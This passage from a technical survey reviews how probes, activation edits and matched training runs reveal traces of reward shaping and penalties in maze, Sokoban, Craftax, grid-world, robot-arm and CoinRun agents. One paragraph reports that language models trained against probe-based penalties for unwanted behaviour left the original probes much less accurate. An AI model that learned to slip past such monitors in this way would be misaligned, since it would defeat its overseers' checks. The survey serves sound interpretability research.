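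In the maze, the researcher could assign each cell a random number, keep it the same in every maze, and fit the probe to predict the number for the mouse's cell. If the probe succeeds, it can memorise a value for each cell, so a probe that predicts distance to the cheese might also be memorising the typical distance from each cell. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, built a different control for an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed its meaning in the game, and refitted the probes.

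Researchers disagree about how much selectivity can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which may make the task trivial and unlike language. It proposes control functions instead. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that control tasks and control functions largely agree in practice. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, because a method that looked selective by other tests scored 74% on a control task. Low selectivity is a warning, but subtracting the control score doesn't measure exactly how much the network contributed.

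A simpler precaution is to limit the size of the probe. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy hardly changed. But a limit that is too strict can make the probe miss information that the network encodes. McGrath and colleagues, who used a penalty that made their probes ignore most activations, give an example. If a network encodes a threat to the queen in the activations for whichever square the queen occupies, a sparse probe may read only the most common squares and miss the threat elsewhere. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that Φ is absent.

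An agent trained without shaping could pass all of these checks if it had learned to compute the distance to the cheese. The checks help show that Φ is decodable because of what the network computes, but they don't show why the network computes it.

### Testing agents on the same states

Shaped and unshaped agents may visit different states, and this alone can make one appear to represent Φ better than the other. Suppose a probe for Φ in the corridor has a mean squared error of 0.002 in every cell for both agents. If one agent spends equal time in all four cells, the variance of Φ in its data is 0.0125, and r² is 1 − 0.002/0.0125 = 0.84. If the other spends 45% of its time in each of the last two cells and 5% in each of the first two, the variance is 0.0061 and r² drops to 0.67.

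An agent's habits can also inflate the score. If it is usually in a particular state at a particular time, the probe can predict the state from the time alone. Allchin checked for such effects by probing the same networks on states from random play as well as from the agents' own play (on-policy probing). On random play, ten automata that had passed the test failed it, and recovery on a five-state counter fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the inflated scores came mainly from how often they visited each one.

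McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using one fixed set of human positions throughout, so any change in accuracy between two points in training had to come from the network. But a fixed set can also be an unfair test. Lomasov and colleagues fitted probes on standard chess positions and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For one concept, a well-placed knight known as an outpost, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drop could equally come from the probe, since it was fitted only to standard positions, and the network itself plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess.

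For the maze, a reasonable compromise is to pool states from both agents' runs and run both networks on all of them. If one agent's training episodes always ended at a pit, the states beyond the pit need separate treatment.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether an agent uses Φ, a researcher can remove the decoded direction and watch what the agent does. Barez and colleagues describe a method called amnesic probing, which replaces the activations h with

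h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where w is the probe's list of coefficients. After this change, w·h̃ is zero in every state, so the probe always gives the same answer. If the mouse starts taking wrong turns, its choices depended on something in that direction. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Removing the direction can also damage other information that overlaps with it.

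Allchin instead edited the activations so that the probe would decode a different state, and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed as the automaton's rules predicted. In seven agents that had received extra training to predict the state, the action changed as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for an edit of the same size in a random direction. Results were mixed for five agents trained only on reward, on a task where the sequence had to end in 101. Although the state was easy to decode on this task, the action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits, and in two of the five agents the edits did no better than random ones.

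Lovering and colleagues tested whether the agent used patterns in Hex by building positions it could win only by responding correctly to a particular pattern. By the end of training, it could win with all the patterns that favour the player who has them. They note that they did not test whether misrepresenting a pattern leads to an error in play.

A decoded quantity can influence a network's output without determining its action. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess network trained much as AlphaZero was. They collected 8,648 puzzles for which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The later moves of the solution were decodable, and interfering with them made the correct move less likely, so the network was using them to some extent. It still played another move, usually a quieter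 one. Steering the activations away from cautious play recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles.

Interventions like these show what a network depends on, but not how that dependence arose. Removing the distance direction could impair navigation as much in an unshaped maze agent as in a shaped one.

### Comparing matched agents

All the methods so far examine a finished network. If training without the shaping term could have produced the same network, no test on that network can establish that the term made a difference. A matched agent shows what training produces without the term. Wichers used this design to study a penalty. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter version, the forked run, in which two or more training runs continue from the same saved network and differ in only one factor.

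Comparing one shaped agent with one unshaped agent is not enough, because chance alone can produce large differences. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random seeds and compared the networks' replies to a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez. The probability of one common reply, the Berlin defence, was 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. A researcher who had changed the reward in the second run and compared it only with the first might have attributed the whole difference to that change. The gap between shaped and unshaped agents has to be clearly larger than the spread within each group.

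Forking late in training would reduce this spread, since Barez and colleagues report that late forks tend to reach closely related solutions, while early forks can diverge. But the agent may have learned most of the task by then, leaving the shaping term less to influence.

The comparison should also test for both possibilities, that shaping makes Φ easier to decode and that it makes Φ harder to decode. In the corridor, shaping makes Φ harder to decode from the critic's output, so a researcher who looked only for better decoding would miss the trace. Subtracting the shaped critic's values from the unshaped critic's values recovers Φ exactly there. Real critics are less accurate, so researchers would have to average the difference over several agents of each kind.

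A difference between matched agents could still reflect better learning in general rather than the designer's choice of potential. Adding a group shaped with another potential, such as straight-line distance instead of distance along the corridors, would help separate the two explanations. If both potentials helped the agents learn equally well, but the groups still differed in how well each distance could be decoded, the choice of potential would be the more likely explanation.

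## What probes have found in maze and game-playing agents

Researchers have found the positions of objects and plans for future moves in the activations of maze and game-playing agents. They mostly studied how the agents work, and few looked for traces of the reward function. Their results still show what probes and edits can find in agents of a realistic size, and some of the agents were trained with penalties and bonuses that a probe could have targeted.

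### A maze agent with one reward

The simplest case is a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues trained and Mini and colleagues later analysed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture of the maze. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode, with no step penalty and no bonus for getting closer.

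During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

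The pull towards the corner is a lasting effect of where the designer put the cheese in the training mazes, not of a shaping term. The reward function would have been the same with the cheese in any other corner. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, with the cheese confined to a top-right area that ranged from 1×1 to 15×15 squares. The two with the smallest areas did not pursue cheese outside the 5×5 corner. In the other 13, cheese nearer the corner was more attractive, but the strength of this effect showed no clear trend with the size of the area. An observer could tell from this effect that the cheese had been near the top right, but not how large the area was. They trained only one network for each size, so chance differences between training runs may have hidden a trend.

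Working by eye, without a probe, Mini and colleagues found activations in the 5×5 network that track the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid over the maze, or 32,768 activations in all. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese.

To test whether the agent uses these 11 channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze and replaced the channels' activations with those from another. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry other information.

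As a control, Mini and colleagues made the same replacement in 11 other channels chosen at random. Averaged over all squares, the action probabilities then changed by 0.60% with the cheese in the same place and 0.54% with it in a random place. For the cheese-tracking channels, the figures were 0.88% and 1.26%. The position of the cheese therefore mattered only in the cheese-tracking channels. The average changes are small, but they can hide large changes at a few forks.

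Mini and colleagues also steered the agent by editing activations directly. They removed the cheese, chose a target square, and set the activation at the matching position in one channel to a high value. They scored the result with

P = [π(a_0 | s_0) · π(a_1 | s_1) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^{1/t}

where the actions a_0 to a_{t−1} lead straight from the start to the target in t steps. P is a kind of average probability per step, so it allows a fair comparison between near and distant targets. In 13×13 mazes, its mean over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent that took the right step with probability 0.647 each time would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that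 the network also locates the cheese by other means.

The agent's pull towards the corner was harder to isolate. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that its paths reached further into the corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting vector to the agent's activations strengthened the pull, but subtracting the vector did not weaken it. The vector can therefore push the agent towards the corner, but it may not be what normally draws the agent there.

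### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of how the network represents a goal. One could object that the channels only encode where the cheese is, which an agent trained to avoid cheese would also need to represent. On this view, the edits give the agent a false belief about the cheese's position without changing its goal.

Another of their experiments supports the objection. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted it at every later step, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if they had hidden the cheese. Subtracting it also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect. An earlier online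 version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* suggests that this is because the network can already see the cheese, so a stronger signal that cheese is present changes nothing. If the vector encoded how much the agent wanted cheese, one would expect adding it to make the agent keener.

The belief reading doesn't explain why, in a few mazes, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behaviour. The earlier version also reports preliminary evidence that later layers use two of the cheese-tracking channels in very different ways, which would be odd if both simply recorded a position. In the discussion below it, a reply to the objection defines cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the network's computation draws the agent to the cheese's location. The channels clearly fit that definition, but it is so broad that it also covers any belief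 the agent needs to reach the cheese.

The interventions show that information about the cheese's position in these channels affects which way the agent turns, but not whether the network separately represents how much the cheese is worth. That value would matter more than the position in a search for traces of reward shaping, because a shaping term changes what outcomes are worth. Mini and colleagues did not probe for the reward.

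A designer who wanted to shape this agent would probably use distance to the cheese as the potential, but distance can be a poor target for a probe. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, a multilayer probe for the distance to a goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a trained representation, a random projection and the goal's raw coordinates. The walls in that maze never move, so the goal's position determines its distance from everywhere else, and any representation that identifies the goal contains enough information to compute that distance. The cheese mazes have different walls each time, which makes distance harder to compute from the picture. A probe there could beat the raw-observation baseline by a wider margin, but that would still not be evidence of shaping.

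### Mazes with more than one object

An agent with several targets may not have separate channels for each. In Heist, a maze game where the agent must collect coloured keys to reach a gem, a trained network used the same channels for every key and for the gem, at different levels of activation. Searching for one channel per goal, as in the cheese maze, would therefore have found none. Adding a single constant to all the activations in one layer could send the agent to a different key first.

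Mazes with several objects could also help to separate belief from motive. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each maze contains a goal object of a fixed colour and shape, and some also contain a distractor that looks different and doesn't affect the reward. A channel that tracked both objects equally closely would be registering objects in general, but if it tracked only the goal, training must have tied it to the object that brings reward. This test isn't possible in the cheese maze, which has only one object.

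These agents also trained with a step penalty. They received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in eleven steps scores a total of zero, and one that never reaches it scores −20. Only the goal can end an episode early, so the best policy is to take the shortest route, which would also be best with discounting alone.

Fitting a probe to the penalty itself would be pointless, because the penalty is the same in every state where the agent incurs it. A probe with all its coefficients at zero and its constant at −0.1 would predict it perfectly from any network, even an untrained one. A researcher would have to choose a related quantity that varies between states, such as the total penalty still to come. For an agent on the shortest route, however, that total is 0.1 times the number of steps remaining, not counting the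 last, so the probe would again be measuring distance to the goal.

### Plans in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues got much clearer probe results in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban on an 8×8 board with four boxes and four targets. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Its network has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and runs through them three times before each move. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

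The agent received a reward of 10 for solving the level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and −0.01 for every step. The discount factor was 0.97.

The rewards for moving boxes on and off targets are close to potential-based shaping. If Φ is the number of boxes on targets, they sum to Φ(s′) − Φ(s). True potential-based shaping would give 0.97Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The difference is 0.03Φ(s′), so on every step before the last, the agent in effect receives an extra 0.03 for each box on a target.

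This potential would nonetheless be a poor target for a probe. The agent's observation labels each square as one of seven types, including a box on a target. A linear probe on the raw observation could compute Φ exactly by counting those squares, so no probe on the activations could do better. Bush and colleagues did not fit a probe to this count or to any of the four rewards.

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts that an agent might use to plan, each defined for every square on the board. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Neither is visible on the board, because both depend on what the agent does later in the episode. The researchers therefore recorded whole episodes and then, for each concept, labelled every square at each step as up, down, left or right,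 or as never if the agent did not do it again in that episode.

The smallest probes Bush and colleagues trained, called 1×1 probes, predict a square's label from the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The baseline probes receive the raw observation of the same square instead. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any planned moves. They therefore used the F1 score, which is high for a label only if the probe finds most of the squares that have it and rarely applies it to others. The table gives the average F1 over the four directions for the second layer, along with results for probes that see a 3×3 patch of squares.

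| Concept | Probe sees | Activations | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | One square | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Agent's next approach | 3×3 squares | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Next push of a box | One square | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Next push of a box | 3×3 squares | 0.93 | 0.41 |

The 1×1 baseline is a weak test because the contents of one square are a poor guide to where the agent will go. The 3×3 results are more convincing. The wider view improved the baseline greatly but the probes on activations only slightly, which suggests that the network's activations at each square already contained the relevant information.

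Bush and colleagues also used probes on all the activations in a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but the probes did only slightly better than the baseline. They concluded that the agent plans in terms of what will happen at each square rather than storing a list of upcoming moves.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acts on these plans. They added the probe's coefficients for a label to the activations at a square, to make the network treat the square as having that label. In one set of 200 hand-made levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They marked the squares on the short path as "never" and the first square of the long path with the direction of travel. In the third layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long path in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors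 of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made the agent push a box along a longer route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. The effect was weaker in the first layer, where the box edits succeeded in 56.2% of cases and random vectors in 31.5%.

These figures are strong evidence that the agent uses its plans, but the plans reveal little about the reward terms. For example, the agent's usual preference for short paths can't be attributed to the step penalty. With a discount factor of 0.97, solving the level one step later lowers the value of the final reward of 10 by 0.3, which is thirty times the penalty for the extra step. An agent trained without the penalty would very probably choose the short path too.

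In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plans can be read without probes. They studied another Sokoban network of the same design and inspected all 96 channels in its three layers. They labelled 59 of them as path channels, in which a high value at a square means the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. When they erased the memory in these channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

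Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing along a probe's direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take an action it would not otherwise have taken, they succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the channels for box movements and in 82.5% with a probe for box movements. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. A probe can therefore decode a concept well without showing precisely how the network stores it. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels, and none of the labels they did assign refers to reward or value, although the same layers feed the network's value estimate.

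Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that connect the path channels. Some of the filters extend a planned path by one square in the direction of movement, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These filters encode how a move changes a position. This knowledge is the same in every state, so a probe that looks for differences between states would not find it, even though it shapes every plan. After the researchers multiplied the filters by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

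### Goals in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* reports a preliminary attempt to find and change an agent's goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The game rewards the player for increasingly complex achievements, which involve surviving, fighting monsters, gathering resources and making tools. Many of the simpler achievements are steps towards harder ones, so the rewards guide the agent much as shaping terms would, although they are part of the game itself.

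The project trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. Some of these were intermediate goals of the kind the game rewards, so the probes' targets were closer to the reward function than those in the maze and Sokoban studies. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

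The probe scores only weakly support that conclusion, because such a strong baseline left the probes little room to do better. The baseline did badly in Sokoban, so the comparison there could show that the network had computed something. The failed steering is better evidence, but it rules out only the directions these probes found.

The project then looked for goals in the weights. It continued training the agent for 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. It ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied the top ones into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01% to 1%, was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained one.

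So a change in reward can alter an agent's behaviour through a small set of weights, even when probes and steering have found no usable goal in its activations. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose an activation x is 1 when a cow is nearby and 0 otherwise, and the agent approaches the cow with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−wx})

If the reward for killing cows raises the weight w from 0.1 to 2, then p rises from 0.52 to 0.88 when a cow is near. The activation x is the same in both agents, so a probe could use it to detect cows equally well in either. The product wx differs between the agents, but within each agent it is just x multiplied by a constant, which a linear probe can undo. Someone with only one of the networks would see that it detects cows and approaches them, but could not tell from a probe's accuracy how strongly training rewarded this.

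*Searching for Goals* reports inconclusive results on what the copied weights do. They might evaluate actions against a goal, but according to the write-up, they more likely strengthen immediate reactions, such as attacking a nearby cow. They also seem to be tied to particular goals the agent had met in training, and the project found no general mechanism that it could direct at a goal of its choice. The penalty on large changes may have encouraged training to concentrate its changes in a few weights, so a reward present from the start could leave a more diffuse trace.

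The method also requires two versions of the agent, because the ranking shows which weights changed between them. The same weights couldn't be identified from a single finished network. Measuring how much the weights change from further training alone would still require a matched copy trained for another 50 million steps on the original reward.

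## Agents trained with and without a penalty

The copied weights in Craftax came from comparing two versions of one agent. Wichers's comparison of agents trained with and without a penalty is the closest existing test of whether a penalty leaves a trace that a probe can decode. Other matched comparisons have tested how penalties and costs affect behaviour.

### Apples, anger and an electric fence

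Wichers built a small grid world that an agent shares with a simulated human. The agent moves left and right along a row of buttons and can press the one beneath it. One button collects apples, which earn reward. Once the agent has taken too many, the human becomes angry and starts taking apples away, which reduces the agent's reward. Another button turns on an electric fence, which lowers the agent's reward on every step. If the human tries to take an apple while the fence is on, it scares the human off and then turns off.

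The best strategy is to turn on the fence only when the human is about to become angry. An agent that turns it on too early loses reward for keeping the fence on longer than necessary, and one that turns it on too late loses apples. To earn a high reward, the agent therefore needs a way to tell how close the human is to anger.

The agent sees an image in which horizontal stripes mark the human and vertical stripes mark the collected apples. The colours and the positions of the buttons and apples vary at random. Wichers trained the agents with DQN, in which a network outputs a Q-value for each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. DQN has no separate policy network or critic, so the penalty directly affects the Q-values the network learns to predict.

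In the matched condition, the human still takes apples, but the agent loses no reward when this happens. Using the fence would only lower its reward, so the agent has no reason to use it or to track the human's mood.

### Decoding the human's mood from 50 examples

Wichers recorded activations from the last hidden layer and trained small neural networks to predict a label that was 0 if the human was angry or the fence had scared the human off, and 1 otherwise. Each classifier was trained on 50 labelled examples. Wichers chose each classifier's settings by random search, trained the best version ten times and scored it on 500 other examples. He repeated this for the four best-performing agents. For the raw-observation baseline, he trained a convolutional network to predict the same label from the image.

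The table gives the average AUCs. Two of the rows use a compressed version of the activations, with fewer dimensions.

| Input to the classifier | Agents with the penalty | Agents without it |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Single best activation | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Compressed activations | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Single best compressed dimension | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Image | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Given one state of each kind, the classifier ranks the pair wrongly 7% of the time for the penalised agents and 21% of the time for the others. Part of that gap could arise because the two kinds of agent visit different states, some of which are easier to label. The image scores give a rough correction for this:

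(0.93 − 0.80) − (0.79 − 0.78) = 0.13 − 0.01 = 0.12

Probes score 0.13 higher on the penalised agents' activations than on the image, but only 0.01 higher for the unpenalised agents. If the image scores capture how hard the two sets of states are to label, the penalty accounts for the 0.12 difference.

With so few labels, these scores measure how easily a classifier can learn the label from an input, and a low score doesn't mean the information is missing. Wichers also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image and reconstructs it. Its reconstructions were good enough for a person to count the apples, but a classifier trained on the compressed version reached an AUC of only 0.60. With thousands of labels, the image classifier might do as well as the one trained on activations. The penalty seems to have made the human's state easier to extract from information the agent already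 had.

The classifier could also have been detecting the agent's next action. If an agent heads for the fence just as the human becomes angry, its preferred action reveals the label. Wichers tested this by training a classifier on the penalised agents' Q-values alone, which gave an AUC of 0.79. The human's state was therefore much easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the Q-values.

### What the penalty explains

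The result supports the modest claim that agents represent a fact about the world more accessibly when their reward depends on it. Here the fact is the human's state, which exists in both conditions. Wichers did not try to decode the penalty itself, and the amount of reward the agent lost per apple can't be inferred from a good score for anger. Training agents with penalties of different sizes could show whether the score depends on the size. The label describes the mood of the human, who is a character in the game. It reflects the designer's wishes only in that the designer chose to make that mood affect the reward.

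The penalty in this experiment also differs from a typical shaping term, which is meant to help the agent learn the same task faster. Removing the penalty makes the fence useless and changes the best strategy, so the two groups of agents were in effect learning different tasks. If a shaping term leaves the best strategy unchanged, the agent needs the same information with or without it, and Wichers's result gives little reason to expect a similar gap.

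In the nearest comparison for potential-based shaping, Allchin also trained some agents with an additional loss for predicting the hidden state directly. Linear probes beat the majority guess by 0.28 in these agents and 0.30 in the shaped ones on the even-or-odd task, and by 0.36 and 0.35 respectively on the counting task. Shaping thus made the state about as decodable as explicit training did.

Allchin also trained unshaped agents for five times as long with the weaker of two learning algorithms. Their score on the counting task rose from 0.02 to 0.34, almost the same as with shaping, but their score on the even-or-odd task was still 0.02 at the end of the longer training. More training can therefore remove a difference between matched agents, but may not do so on every task. Wichers reports results only for the selected agents, so it is unclear whether further training would have changed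 the unpenalised ones. Those agents had no incentive to learn more about the human, whereas Allchin's unshaped agents still needed the hidden state to earn their reward.

### How far to trust the difference

Wichers reports averages without any measure of spread. If the scores of individual agents have a standard deviation of s in each group, the difference between two averages of four agents has a standard error of about 0.71s. The observed difference of 0.14 is at least two standard errors if s is below about 0.10. An s that small seems plausible, but the results don't confirm it. The rows of the table add little evidence because they are different ways of reading the same agents.

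Wichers trained agents with various settings and kept those with the highest reward, which may also have widened the gap. With the penalty, an agent gets a high reward partly by using the fence at the right moment, so this selection favours agents that track the human well. Without the penalty, it favours agents that are good at collecting apples. The result therefore applies to agents that have mastered their tasks, and a penalised agent that played badly might look much more like an unpenalised one.

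The main classifiers were non-linear, so their performance may partly reflect their own computation rather than what the agent represents. The single-activation scores largely address this concern. Ranking states by one activation requires no non-linear computation, and it still gave an AUC of 0.88 with the penalty and 0.73 without. Wichers concludes that a single unit represents most of the information about the human's preferences. AUC doesn't measure what share of the information a unit represents, but the score does show that one unit ranks the states well.

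Differences in behaviour are harder to rule out. Agents without the penalty have no reason to turn on the fence, so their data probably contain few cases in which the fence scared the human off. Their label would mostly mean anger, while the penalised agents' label would mix anger with the effects of their own button presses. The similar image scores suggest the two sets of states were about equally difficult for a classifier that sees the screen, but the activations could still make one kind of case especially easy to recognise. Comparing the agents on a pooled set of states would be a better test.

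Researchers also have to fit a new probe to each agent, as Wichers did, because a penalty can change how a network encodes what it penalises. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with penalties computed from probes for unwanted behaviour. The behaviour became less common, but newly fitted linear probes could still decode the corresponding concept in most settings, even when the original probe had become much less accurate.

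All of Wichers's evidence comes from one simple environment with one kind of simulated human. Repeating the experiment with more agents, linear probes and a shared set of states would take few resources. A replication could also add a third group of agents trained with a penalty that doesn't depend on the human.

### The cost of waiting in Sokoban

In some experiments, the agent's behavior shows a trace of the penalty. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent that sometimes walks in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box. These cycles mostly begin within the first five steps of a level. They look wasteful, since each step carries a penalty of 0.1.

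The cycles appear to give the network more time to compute. The accuracy of probes for its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them. Giving the network six rounds of computation before its first move eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with one such round for each of its steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

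The original agent could not stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could also wait. The penalty for moving stayed at 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three training runs for each value. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited instead of walking in circles. The total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant, decreasing slightly. The agents solved between about 60% and 70% of medium-difficulty levels, so their skill was similar but not identical.

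An observer could guess which of these agents had been trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, but could not work out which reward terms the designer had used. A penalty of 0.05 for waiting and 0.1 for moving gives exactly the same rewards as a penalty of 0.1 for every step plus a bonus of 0.05 for waiting. The agents' preference for waiting indicates that it was penalized less than moving, and the strength of that preference is at best a rough guide to the size of the difference.

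Differences in behavior are also weaker evidence of what a probe could decode than differences in activations are. If two agents behave differently in the same situation, their weights must differ, but the difference could lie entirely in the output layer, like the single weight in the example of the agent and the cow. A probe on the earlier layers would then find no sign of the penalty, even though the penalty had changed the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often the agents waited, circled and solved levels, and those measurements don't rule this out.

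### A robot that learned about obstacles only from reward

A newer matched comparison shows more clearly where the agent's information came from. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal beyond two pillars. The policy network receives the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the goal, but nothing about the pillars. Each pillar is within 15 mm of the same place in every episode, and the arm can pass through the pillars without resistance. Anything the network learns about them must therefore come through the reward.

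All the agents pay 0.05 per step and a further 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. Some also pay a penalty for coming close. At the height of the pillars, the penalty for each pillar is

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

where d is the distance in millimetres from the pillar's surface. It is zero beyond 80 mm and stays at its maximum of 1.5 inside the pillar. Hao calls the expression in brackets a potential, but the agent pays the cost directly at each step, with no difference taken between successive states. The term is therefore an ordinary penalty, and Hao intended it to change the best policy.

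Over 30 training runs, agents trained with the proximity penalty kept an average minimum distance of 47.9 mm from the pillars. Agents trained without it but otherwise identically kept 8.4 mm, and agents that also lacked a separate penalty for passing over the top kept 9.6 mm. The difference between agents with and without the proximity penalty is several times the spread between runs, so it is much better established than the one in Wichers's experiment.

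The usual measure of success would not have revealed this. With pillars of the training size, the penalised agents reached the goal without a collision 94.3% of the time and the third group 92.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm, the figures fell to 89.4% and 9.5%. The agents could not see the change, so they followed the same paths, but only the penalised agents had left enough room.

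Hao set the penalty to begin at 80 mm, but the agents came within 48 mm, where one pillar reduces their reward by about 0.24 per step. They evidently gained more from a shorter path than they lost to the penalty. A narrower penalty zone with a larger weight might produce the same margin, so an observer who measured 48 mm could infer something about what the designer wanted, but not that the penalty began at 80 mm.

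Other changes to the reward had hardly any effect on the margin. Hao removed the proximity penalty and raised the collision penalty for each step inside a pillar from 0.2 to 5. The average minimum distance was 9.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm before. With a collision penalty of 10, it was 17.3 mm, but the results varied widely, and only 3 of 10 agents kept more than 20 mm away. This is because a collision penalty gives an agent no reason to leave extra room once its path is clear. A designer can therefore increase the collision penalty 25-fold and leave almost no visible sign of the change in the agent's path.

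This set-up would suit a probing experiment because the observations contain no pillar data. One target could be the distance from the arm's tip to the nearest pillar. The pillars barely move, so a flexible probe could compute that distance from the tip's coordinates alone. A linear probe, compared against a baseline that uses only those coordinates, would better test whether the proximity penalty had made the distance easier to extract.

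### Obstacles that end the episode

Termination rules raise the same problem in CoinRun, a platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, in which a character runs from the left of a level to a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns a fixed reward, and nothing else gives or takes away reward. Hitting an obstacle kills the character and ends the level. Levels also end after 1,000 steps.

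Researchers who later analysed a trained CoinRun network found that obstacles usually lowered its value estimate. They used attribution, a method that divides a network's output among its activations. For an activation a_i in a chosen layer, the attribution to the value V is

a_i × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂a_i (αa) dα

To compute the attributions, one raises all the activations in the layer together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each contributes to the change in V. The attributions sum to the total change. They were mostly positive for coins and negative for enemies and buzzsaws, although the sign was sometimes the opposite of the expected one.

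An obstacle can lower the value by killing the character or by delaying it. The discount factor was 0.999, so a delay of ten steps lowers the value by only about 1%. In one frame, the network apparently misidentified the character as a buzzsaw, and the estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85%. A delay would have to last about 100 steps to have that effect. An additional 10% risk of death is a more natural explanation, and death matters here only because it ends the episode before the character gets the coin.

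The policy also used this information. When the researchers edited the weights to remove the direction associated with buzzsaws, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible instead raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

It is reasonable to call the negative attributions a consequence of the termination rule, since the game has no explicit penalty that could explain them. But the attributions alone would not identify the rule. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used a simplified CoinRun with a reward of 5 for the coin and −5 for hitting an obstacle or running out of time. If p is the chance of reaching the coin, the expected return without discounting is

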